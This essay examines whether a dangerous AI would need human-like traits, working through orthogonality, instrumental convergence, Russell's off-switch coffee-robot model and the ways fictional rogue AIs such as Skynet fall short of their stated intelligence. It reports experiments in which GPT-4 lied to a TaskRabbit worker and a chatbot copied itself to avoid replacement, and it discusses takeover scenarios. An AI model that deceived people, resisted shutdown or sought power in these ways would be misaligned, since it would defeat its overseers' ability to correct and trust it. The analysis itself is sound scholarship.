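# Whether a dangerous AI must think like a human, and why fictional rogue AIs are called implausibly stupid

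## What the question asks and the terms it uses

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much intelligence, and what sort, a machine would need before it could do catastrophic harm or take control away from humans. Some expect serious danger only from a machine with something like a human mind, with wants, common sense and perhaps consciousness. Others think only what the machine can do matters. A related complaint is that rogue AIs are implausibly stupid. Viewers say this about film AIs that the script presents as intelligent, and some sceptics say it about the AIs described in serious arguments about risk, which they think could not exist.

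In films about rogue AI, a machine that supposedly outthinks all of humanity typically loses to a few people with guns, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. Real programs do not think as people do, but they already beat people at very hard tasks. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody has a version that a person could read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked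 the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Clarifying the terms may help, but it will not end the dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final; 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and what causes what, but rarely about facts concerning today's systems. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The sample covers only one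 podcast's guests, but the finding counts against the idea that the two sides merely use words differently. Across the whole collection, though, speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so a listener often has to guess what a word means.

### Kind, level, goals and power

A claim that an AI is or isn't "intelligent enough" to be dangerous can be about four separate things: what kind of intelligence it has, how intelligent it is, what goals it serves, and how much power it holds.

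The kind of intelligence a system has depends on how it works and what traits it has. Human-like intelligence resembles ours in its workings or in traits such as consciousness, emotion or common sense. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. He wrote that the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because we base our sense of difference on people.

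Level is how much a system can do. In *Some moral and technical consequences of automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener separated intelligence from performance. A machine that does not exceed human intelligence in any way may still outperform people at a task. He thought this alone could cause trouble, because people may work out how the machine does its job only long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to help.

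Goals are what the system works towards. Power is what it can change outside itself, through money, machinery, network access or people who do as it asks. A chess engine plays far better than any person, uses methods unlike a person's, works towards a goal its programmers chose, and has no power beyond the board. A head of state of ordinary intelligence may command an army. The same AI model has much more power with unrestricted access to a cloud computing centre than it has answering customers' questions for a shop, although its level of intelligence is the same.

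The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to guide, divides the question in much the same way. It argues that for AI to escape human control, it needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. These correspond to level, goals and power, though a propensity is only a tendency to behave in some way and need not come from anything like a wish. The report does not include kind among these conditions. It defines the relevant abilities, including the ability to infer what other people believe, purely by observable outputs and effects, and says explicitly that the definitions assume nothing about consciousness.

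### The basic terms

*Capability* means what a system can reliably do, regardless of how it does it. Claude's proof shows mathematical capability whether or not anything inside Claude resembles a mathematician's insight.

An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. For example, a program that compares fares to Lisbon, buys a ticket and rebooks if the airline cancels is an agent, while a chatbot that lists the flights is hardly acting as one.

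A *misaligned* system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its makers and users do not want. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that writers differ over whether misalignment belongs to goals or to behaviour. The word also covers trivial cases as well as terrible ones, so a misaligned AI is not necessarily dangerous. On a definition by goals, for example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned.

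*Human-level AI* is about as capable as a skilled person across most mental work. It could, for example, do the desk work of an accountant, an engineer and a translator, each to a competent professional's standard. *Superintelligence* is far more capable than the best humans at almost all mental work. It would plan better than the best generals and do better physics than the best physicists. Both terms describe the range of a system's abilities as well as their level, so one brilliant mathematical proof is not enough to show that a system qualifies. Neither term implies that the system is human-like.

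A *takeover* happens when AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. For example, AI agents that run a country's power grid and weapons might lock the government out, then do the same elsewhere until nobody can dislodge them. *Loss of control* is a broader term for any case in which AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it, including cases where people gradually cede control without a struggle. A ministry might rely on AI advice for so long that no official could run it without that advice. An AI could also do catastrophic harm without a takeover, such as by helping someone make a weapon.

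Thorstad lays out an argument by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, that uses most of these terms. By 2070, the argument goes, building powerful AI agents will be possible and affordable, and people will have strong incentives to do it. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The argument doesn't require the agents to feel anything or to think as people do. Someone who believes that only a human-like mind could plan on such a scale can still reject the first step, but would then need to explain why this level of ability requires that kind of mind.

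### Two disputed theses about goals

The steps about misalignment and power-seeking rely on two theses, both of which depend on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) explains final goals as an agent's reason for being, the goals served by everything else it does. Instrumental goals are means to those final goals.

The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named and formulated in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that a machine could have any amount of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might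 not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not which goals engineers will find easy to instil. Readers often object that a truly wise being would see what is good and act on it. Bostrom replies that such wisdom may need some further faculty, which a machine could lack and still plan superbly. This reply protects the thesis, but it relies on a rather narrow meaning of "intelligence".

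*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) proposed the idea in *The Basic AI Drives*, which describes tendencies that advanced systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom later generalized the idea and named it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. A sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess, and a reason to seize more computing resources. Neither reason requires malice or fear of death. Bostrom's list of such means is self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger,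 and he pointed out that most people file tax returns without anyone saying they have a drive to do so.

Critics of orthogonality have mostly focused on AI as people actually build it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values from the same text that gives them human knowledge, and that they need those values to identify what is relevant. Without them, he says, any intelligence would face more possibilities than a physical computer could search. If he is right, today's training methods tend to produce intelligence and human values together. Bostrom's claim about what is possible could still be true, but it would be much less alarming. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

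Thorstad objects that instrumental convergence conflates claims of very different strength. It is easy to grant that power would help with many goals. The claim that many agents will pursue power is stronger, and the claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Thorstad says that money would help with plenty of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The example is good, but it works because he has those other concerns. Whether an AI would have them, and give them enough weight, is the alignment problem.

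*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines convergent instrumental goals formally. It uses a "random agent", which maximises expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) for a utility function picked at random. When the agent must choose between two branches of a decision tree, *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ, favouring *t*ᵢ counts as a convergent instrumental goal if the agent is likely to choose *t*ᵢ. If one branch holds only shutdown and the other holds a hundred different outcomes, most randomly picked utility functions will rank something in the larger branch highest, so most random agents will avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the philosopher Gallow's objection that random desires produce only biases towards such choices, never guarantees. Developers also do not pick goals at random, so the calculation describes what to expect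 of an agent when nothing is known about its goals, although people usually know something about them.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes an older objection to the chess robot example. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions its designers gave it to search, so more computing power could never lead it to guard its off switch. That seems right about chess programs, but the argument is weaker for agents that create files, take actions on the web and delegate tasks to other agents, since the space they search already includes a good part of the world.

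### Two charges of stupidity

People who call a rogue AI implausibly stupid may be making either of two criticisms, and evidence for one does not support the other.

Critics who call fictional rogue AIs implausibly stupid mean that the AI acts below its stated ability. It is described as a superintelligence, but a careful general would beat it. A better writer could fix this inconsistency. The criticism has no bearing on whether a real system with the stated ability would be dangerous, although someone who has seen many such films may expect a real one to be as easy to defeat.

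Some critics of serious risk arguments say that the AI in them is too foolish to be possible. They usually target a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In Heylighen's retelling, programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, but it measures success by smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Critics including Bill Hibbard, whose proposal had prompted the story, reply that confusing happiness with smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Thorstad similarly argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligent agent would have such a primitive grasp of morality or human instructions.

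Someone who accepts orthogonality will answer that the machine has not made a mistake. It may understand what its makers meant by happiness and still pursue smiles with great skill, because its training gave it that goal. The critics assume that a superintelligence would understand what we want, but they also need a reason to think it would want the same thing.

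## Which human traits a dangerous AI could lack

We can test whether a dangerous AI would need a particular human trait by imagining the system without that trait but with the same abilities, and asking whether it would still be dangerous. This is harder than it sounds, because some abilities may depend on the trait. A critic who thinks so has to say which ability would be lost, and why.

### Consciousness

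The philosopher John Searle thought a machine would have to be conscious to set out to destroy us, because it would have to really want to, and without consciousness it can't really want anything. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes at length from his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Searle granted that it doesn't matter whether a computer that flies planes or wins at chess is conscious. He also readily accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but not that robots would decide to do it themselves, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations".

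Searle relied on his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. The answers are fluent, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer running a program understands nothing either.

Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts all this for the sake of argument but denies that it makes anyone safer. Searle admits that a program could in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. The duplicate would contain structures that function like beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls z-beliefs and z-desires (z for zombie). If the original person can come to want to wipe out humanity, the duplicate can come to z-want it. He also gives the example of a chess program that, after tuning through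 many games against itself, can have a strong tendency to put both rooks on the c-file (one of the board's eight columns) in certain positions, even though its programmers never told it to. The program can beat its opponent whether it has a desire or a z-desire.

Bill Hibbard, the critic of Yudkowsky's smiley-face story, disagreed with Searle in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), writing that consciousness is irrelevant because the danger lies in what the machine does. People can share Searle's low opinion of machine minds without accepting his conclusion. In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Luciano Floridi agreed that digital systems can neither think nor know, but said they outperform us in more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

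Searle may well be right that an unconscious machine cannot be malicious. That affects how we should describe a disaster, and perhaps whom we should blame for it, but not whether it can happen. Someone else could still argue that high-level planning requires consciousness, but Searle can't easily argue this because he has already granted that the behaviour is possible without it.

### Emotion and malice

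Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that an "evil" AI would need traits such as vengeance and bellicosity, which no programmer would bother to include (quoted in Torres, 2017, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*). Shermer also cited the science writer Michael Chorost, who thinks that an AI without feelings could not want anything, let alone fight off human resistance. Torres answers that a bulldozer has no feelings either, but it will wreck a city if someone wedges the throttle forward with a shoe.

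The bulldozer is a rather weak example because it can't adapt, so a deep ditch would stop it. Torres borrows a better example from Häggström, a heat-seeking missile. It feels nothing about its target, but it corrects its course whenever the target turns. Chorost's claim was about wanting, and this pursuit is the part of wanting that matters to the pilot being targeted.

Stephen Hawking thought an AI could be dangerous without malice. In an exchange reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), a teacher told him that students kept raising the *Terminator* films. The teacher kept telling them that the real danger was software ruthlessly optimizing a function that people had written. Hawking replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He gave the example of someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project who probably doesn't hate ants, but who will drown them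 if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded. Hawking did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

Hawking's engineer bears the ants no malice, but has a goal that ignores them and vastly more power than they do. That power comes from dams, money, laws and centuries of other people's technology. The example therefore shows that a sufficiently powerful system could destroy us without hating us, but not how an AI would become that powerful.

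### A drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by Torres, believes that people who fear a takeover are projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from one of his books, Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection is competitive, so humans evolved reasoning together with urges to beat rivals and amass resources. A mind designed by engineers could lack those urges. It could resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

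The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun supported the same argument with evidence from animals in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are also intelligent. They live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.

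Pinker's argument is persuasive about inborn urges. It relies on much the same premise as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence doesn't determine goals, though Pinker finds this reassuring and Bostrom finds it alarming. But people also seek power without wanting it for its own sake. A shy doctor may run for parliament because it is the only way to get a hospital built.

Instrumental convergence would give machines reasons like the doctor's. Hawking agreed that a designed AI need not have the drives of an evolved animal, but expected it to acquire similar ones in this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same argument in reply to Pinker and LeCun in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

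In 2019 Russell argued the point with Zador and LeCun in an online discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions that lead to new situations with certain probabilities, and some situations bring a reward. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

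Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the human alone, it gets 1 − *p* on average. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Pressing is better for any *p* above zero because the robot values only the coffee. Russell gets this result without giving the robot hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct.

His opponents objected, in effect, that the model leaves out terms that any real case would have. LeCun said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. Both objections can be added to the model. If the robot incurs a penalty *c* for harming the human, and pressing the button carries a probability *r* that other people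 stop the robot before it gets the coffee, then pressing yields 1 − *r* − *c*. The robot presses only if *p* is greater than *r* + *c*, so a large enough penalty or risk of being stopped would deter it.

LeCun also replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived, that people can add new terms to its objective when it misbehaves, and that they could build a specialized machine to stop it. Russell answered that designers already put wrong objectives into powerful systems, citing Facebook, which once maximized clicks. LeCun had cited the same case as evidence that companies fix bad objectives. The case partly supports both of them, since the mistake happened and people could correct it, but Facebook's software had no ability to resist the correction.

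The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, thought the disagreement was ultimately about whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell might not. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) complained that nobody had debated the right question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best course for an agent, or that an agent learns to seek it.

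Russell's reply doesn't require an inborn urge, but it does require an agent that pursues goals consistently enough to plan for them. The calculation in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, assumes an agent that always maximizes expected utility. A common defence of this assumption is that any other agent would accept combinations of bets that are sure to lose, so training would remove the habit. Tarsney is sceptical of that defence. He also proves that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks all of an agent's options, so we can't predict what it will do just from knowing that it wants power. He expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which suggests that they are least informative about modest systems.

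The agent must also care very little about what happens to people, or care much more about something else. Thorstad calls the first case "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. He calls the second "rapid swamping", in which an agent values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. An agent with a long-running goal and much to gain might fit one of these descriptions, but a robot that fetches one coffee and stops is unlikely to.

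### Human ways of reasoning

A chess engine beats people without thinking as they do. From the current position, it lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, building a tree of possible games. The tree is much too large to search to the end. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side gives nearly two billion sequences of moves.

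The engine therefore stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function. This function turns a position into a number that is positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. It may include factors such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Häggström explains that programs tune the weights of such factors by playing many fast games against versions of themselves and keeping the values that win. Many modern engines use a neural network to evaluate positions.

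Then the engine works backwards. Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, Black has one reply that leads to a score of +3 and another that leads to −2. After B, the replies lead to +0.5 and +0.3. Black would choose the lower score in each case, so A is worth −2, B is worth +0.3, and the engine plays B. It applies the same rule at every level of the tree, taking the highest score when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's. If it has already examined B and then finds the reply to A that leads to −2, it can ignore Black's other replies to A, because A is already worse than B. Skipping replies this way can save a lot of work.

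A chess grandmaster seriously considers only a handful of moves. Experience lets a strong player see at a glance that a king is exposed or that a knight belongs on a certain square, and much of the player's thinking is in plans, such as trading the bishops and then attacking the dark squares. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) mentions in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that grandmasters occasionally try to win with an amusing arrangement of the pieces. Chess engines have no sense of amusement, yet the best ones are now much stronger than any grandmaster. A neural network that scores positions is perhaps a little closer to the grandmaster's glance, but it doesn't need the grandmaster's other traits.

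Chess suits this method unusually well, though. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and checkmate is unambiguous. The engine can also simulate a sequence of moves with very little computation and calculate exactly what position would result. Outside the game, a planner isn't given a list of legal moves, and trying something out may take years.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because somebody has to run the experiments. Pinker makes a related point by quoting the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a better chip in an instant but then has to get it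 manufactured, which takes factories, energy and materials from all over the world. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could gain power overnight by thinking alone. But they apply just as much to a human genius, so they do not show that an AI would be held back by lacking a human way of reasoning.

The Riemann proof falls somewhere between chess and the open world. Finding it took new mathematics, for which there was no list of legal moves, but the proof checker Lean could check each step. The proof is strong evidence that a machine can be creative when its work can be checked this way, and weaker evidence about politics or war, which have no such check.

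### Whether a general intelligence would be a person

Deutsch argues that a truly general AI would have to be like us because the open world differs from a game. A chess engine has a fixed goal and fixed constraints, whereas a thinker in the open world faces unknown constraints and may discover that its goal was the wrong one. Progress there requires new explanations, which come from guessing and criticizing the guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. Goals are ideas too, so a general intelligence would have to be free to revise them. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play or invent a better game. Deutsch calls any such being a person. More recently, in The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations.

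Deutsch thinks such an AI "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are", and his remedy is to give it full rights and a place in an open society. He rejects the idea of a brilliant machine with one mad goal. He argues that restricting a creative mind to one direction of thought makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and he points to prehistoric societies that suppressed new ideas and hardly progressed for hundreds of thousands of years. He also denies that an AI could ever be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects, because any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, so a human brain with enough time and memory could think whatever the AI thinks.

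This is probably the best argument that human-likeness matters, because it specifies which ability an unhuman machine would lack. It depends on the claim that nobody can be freely creative about means while keeping a fixed end. Deutsch's example of prehistoric societies doesn't really test that claim, since he says they suppressed new ideas about everything. Fanatics can be very inventive in pursuing a goal they never question. The Riemann proof also counts somewhat against Deutsch, although his defenders could reply that a proof nobody can read has not explained anything yet.

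Kelly points out a simpler weakness in the comparison with universal computers, which are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory. In real life, speed can determine who survives. Deutsch expects technology to speed up human thought too, but an AI that became faster first might need only a brief lead to do harm.

Kelly expects machine minds to be very unlike ours. He calls them "artificial aliens" and thinks their strangeness will be their main value. He objects to ranking minds on a ladder with animals at the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence at the top. Animals and machines each have their own mixture of strengths. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, and a calculator excels at arithmetic. Since engineers can't optimize everything at once, Kelly expects no single machine to do everything better than people, and he concludes that "smarter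 than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. He calls this "cold comfort" to an animal that survives only because we allow it. Kelly is right that a single score for intelligence would hide a great deal, but a dangerous AI would only need to be good enough at whatever decides a conflict. It could still be worse than a squirrel at unrelated tasks such as finding acorns.

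### A body, and something to lose

The Terminator is strong and armoured but lacks extreme intelligence, the one feature worth worrying about, according to The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*. An AI without a body might make a fortune on the stock market, hack computers or give personal advice to millions of people until they depended on it. Torres similarly counts laboratory equipment, satellites and the global economy among a superintelligence's possible "fingers or tentacles". Pinker objects that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", and LeCun adds that its hardware could be physically attacked.

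An AI doesn't need a body of its own, but it does need robots or hired people to do physical work for it, and people already do paid work for strangers. Depending on them limits the AI's power, but has little to do with how human it is.

A body might also matter if a machine needs one to want anything. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, argues that we fear desire in AI, and that today's systems have none. The essay checks two popular stories against the transcripts of the experiments behind them. One came from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told television audiences that the language model GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied to him about being visually impaired. But researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and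 a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track.

The other story came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Researchers at Apollo Research had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that the company was replacing it because of that goal and explaining how it might copy itself.

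Hinton defended his interpretation with the same instrumental argument that Russell uses. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that a person sent to get a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that a machine would need the precarious organization of a real body before it could care about surviving. A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself, taking in nutrients while holding its boundary together, so some things are good for it and others bad. A chatbot's words don't affect whether it continues to exist, so it has nothing to lose. If a machine did have such a body, he thinks survival would be its most basic goal rather than a step towards ours, and it would make a poor servant that might refuse a request to go to Mars.

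The essay is right that Harari's and Hinton's versions of the two stories left out how much the researchers had supplied. But this doesn't refute the instrumental argument, which already assumes that people give the system a goal. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the self-preserving behaviour in such experiments to systems pursuing goals with tools and some awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. Di Paolo's account is about what it would take to care about staying alive, but a system could act to stay switched on without caring.

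Mitchell's example is evidence against the idea that every errand leads an AI to seek power. But she warns that an AI with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm while "just role-playing". According to the essay, we likewise have no reason to fear that AIs will deceive or destroy us to avoid shutdown, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." These large exceptions mean that an AI can do harm without real desires, although one with no lasting wants may be more likely to drop a dangerous project when its instructions change.

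### Understanding people without being like them

A dangerous AI may still need some ability to understand and predict people. A chess engine doesn't need information about its particular opponent, because it chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. But someone trying to fool a bank's fraud department has to know what the staff expect, what they will believe and when they go home. An AI that tried to take control of a world run by people would also have to predict them, and make plans that work through contracts, elections and supply chains. Some harms require much less understanding of people. For example, a system that helped a murderer design a pathogen might need to understand only biology.

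An AI could predict what people will think and do without sharing their feelings and motives, or even working in a similar way. A hunter may know where deer drink and what frightens them without being thirsty or afraid. The TaskRabbit story is a similar case, even after accounting for the researchers' help. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 came up with the excuse that it had a vision impairment, and he believed it. The Quanta essay explains that the internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with captchas, which made this a statistically likely excuse. That may be the only reason GPT-4 gave it.

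The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a machine could so easily understand people's problems without caring about them. He says that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people gave it without understanding the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems, but they are "none of its concern" because they involve things that people value and left out of its objective. The guide in The Conversation describes an imaginary intelligent spam filter that knows its makers did not want it to kill anyone but has no motive to respect their wishes. It can use what it knows about them to seem harmless while it is still weak. Pinker would object that interpreting people's intentions is part of intelligence, but a machine that understood an order might still not obey it.

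The distinction is less clear for language models than for the hunter and the deer. Language models learn to predict people by imitating human writing, and if Heylighen is right, they absorb human values along the way. In that case, a language model may behave more like a person than a chess engine does, whether or not it feels anything. That is only partly reassuring, because it also learned from liars and tyrants.

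## How fictional rogue AIs fall short of their supposed intelligence

A critic can check whether a fictional AI acts below its stated ability by asking whether a machine with the abilities, goals and knowledge the story gives it would act that way. If an ordinary viewer can think of a plan that would clearly serve the machine's goals better, and nothing in the story rules that plan out, the story is inconsistent.

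A machine far cleverer than the viewer should do at least as well as the viewer's own idea. This test only sets a minimum, so it is fair even though nobody can say what a superintelligence would actually do. A fan can always suppose that the machine had some deep reason for a strange move, but that excuse is less convincing when the machine then loses because of the move.

Whether a fictional AI falls short depends on the intelligence and goals the story gives it. A robot presented as dim can act dim without inconsistency, and a machine that spares an enemy out of love has made no error if love is one of its goals.

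### Killing the people who know how to make you

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Capek, introduced the word "robot" and contains one of the oldest examples of the problem. In the play, a factory makes robot workers from artificial living matter. The general manager, Domin, tells a visitor that they have "an enormously developed intelligence" but no soul. His typist, a robot called Sulla, knows four languages. A later model, Radius, has a better brain than any human, and Domin's wife Helena puts him in the library so that he can read everything.

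The robots can't reproduce. New ones come only from the factory, which follows a formula in a manuscript by their inventor, old Rossum. One of the scientists calls it the managers' "trump card", because without it the robots would soon have to give in.

The robots rebel anyway. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships. They storm the factory and kill everyone there who knows how to make robots, sparing only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. Helena burnt both copies of the manuscript that morning. In the epilogue, the robots have dug up a billion tons of coal and keep nine million spindles running, but the machines that should make new robots produce only shapeless lumps. Eight million robots have died in a year, and within twenty years none will be left. Radius offers Alquist the earth in exchange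 for the formula.

A careful rebel would have taken the scientists prisoner and made them produce a few batches of robots under supervision before deciding whether to kill anyone. The robots' best excuse is that they didn't know about the fire, and Radius protests that the formula "was written down". But they killed the experts before they had the manuscript or any proof that they could follow it.

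A fuller translation of Capek's *R.U.R.* makes the robots' mistake of killing the people who could make more of them look worse. Two of the scientists remember most of the process for making robots and lack only the recipe for two substances. One of them, Dr Gall, used to make these substances himself, and he thinks he might need years of experiments to recover the recipe. A captive Gall would therefore have been worth far more to the robots than the half a billion in cash another manager tries to bribe them with. When Alquist warns after the killing that the robots will all die without people, Radius replies that there are no people and orders everyone back to work.

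The charge is a little unfair to most of the robots. Domin is a salesman, and in the same scene he says his cheaper models have "average intelligence". In the fuller translation, Gall has improved only a few hundred robots, but Radius, who leads the attack, is one of them.

Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* argues that Capek's play is about class warfare, and that people who read it as a warning about machines have missed the point. Radius tells Alquist that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and advises him to read history. If Capek meant the robots to repeat human folly, the mistake is theirs rather than his, but their plan is still a bad one for minds with an enormously developed intelligence.

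### Skynet's soldiers and assassins

Slate's *Your Artificial Intelligence Cheat Sheet* (2016), by Jacob Brogan, calls *The Terminator* "arguably the most canonical killer A.I. text". In the 1984 film, Skynet is an American defence network. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, calls it "a new order of intelligence" and says it decided humanity's fate in a microsecond. Skynet starts a nuclear war that kills three billion people, according to the broadcaster KQED, then spends decades hunting the survivors with armed machines, some of them built to look like people. When the human resistance is about to win, Skynet sends one android back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, the future mother of the resistance's leader.

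Many critics object first to the androids. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) calls armies of killer robots an incredibly unlikely way for the world to end. A footnote on the educational site AISafety.info criticizes the idea of making a killer robot in human form as "so inefficient".

Stuart Armstrong's complaint is slightly different. He wrote in The Conversation that the Terminator lacks extreme intelligence, referring to the android that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays. That android passes the consistency test because nobody in the film claims it is a genius. It relies on guns, persistence and a phone book page listing the Sarah Connors of Los Angeles.

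Armstrong thinks people should instead fear an AI made purely of software. It could copy itself, train each copy at high speed in a different skill, and link the copies into a committee with the talents of Edison, Einstein, Napoleon and the Buddha. If a problem needed more minds, it could make millions more copies. Skynet looks very poor by this standard, since it is still losing an infantry war after more than thirty years.

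The film also shows Skynet growing living human skin for its androids and building a time machine, so it must be excellent at biology and physics. A machine with those skills should have a better way to kill people in cellars, such as a disease, than sending soldiers to search the cellars one by one.

Skynet also uses time travel poorly. It could send several assassins at once, choose a year when Sarah was a small child, or send its younger self a warning. The first film partly excuses this by explaining that Skynet has little time, because the resistance has already smashed its defences, and that it knows only Sarah's name and city, because the war destroyed most of the records. *Terminator 2* (1991) weakened these excuses by revealing that Skynet had sent a second assassin to a different year, even though it could have sent both to the same night.

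### The case for Skynet

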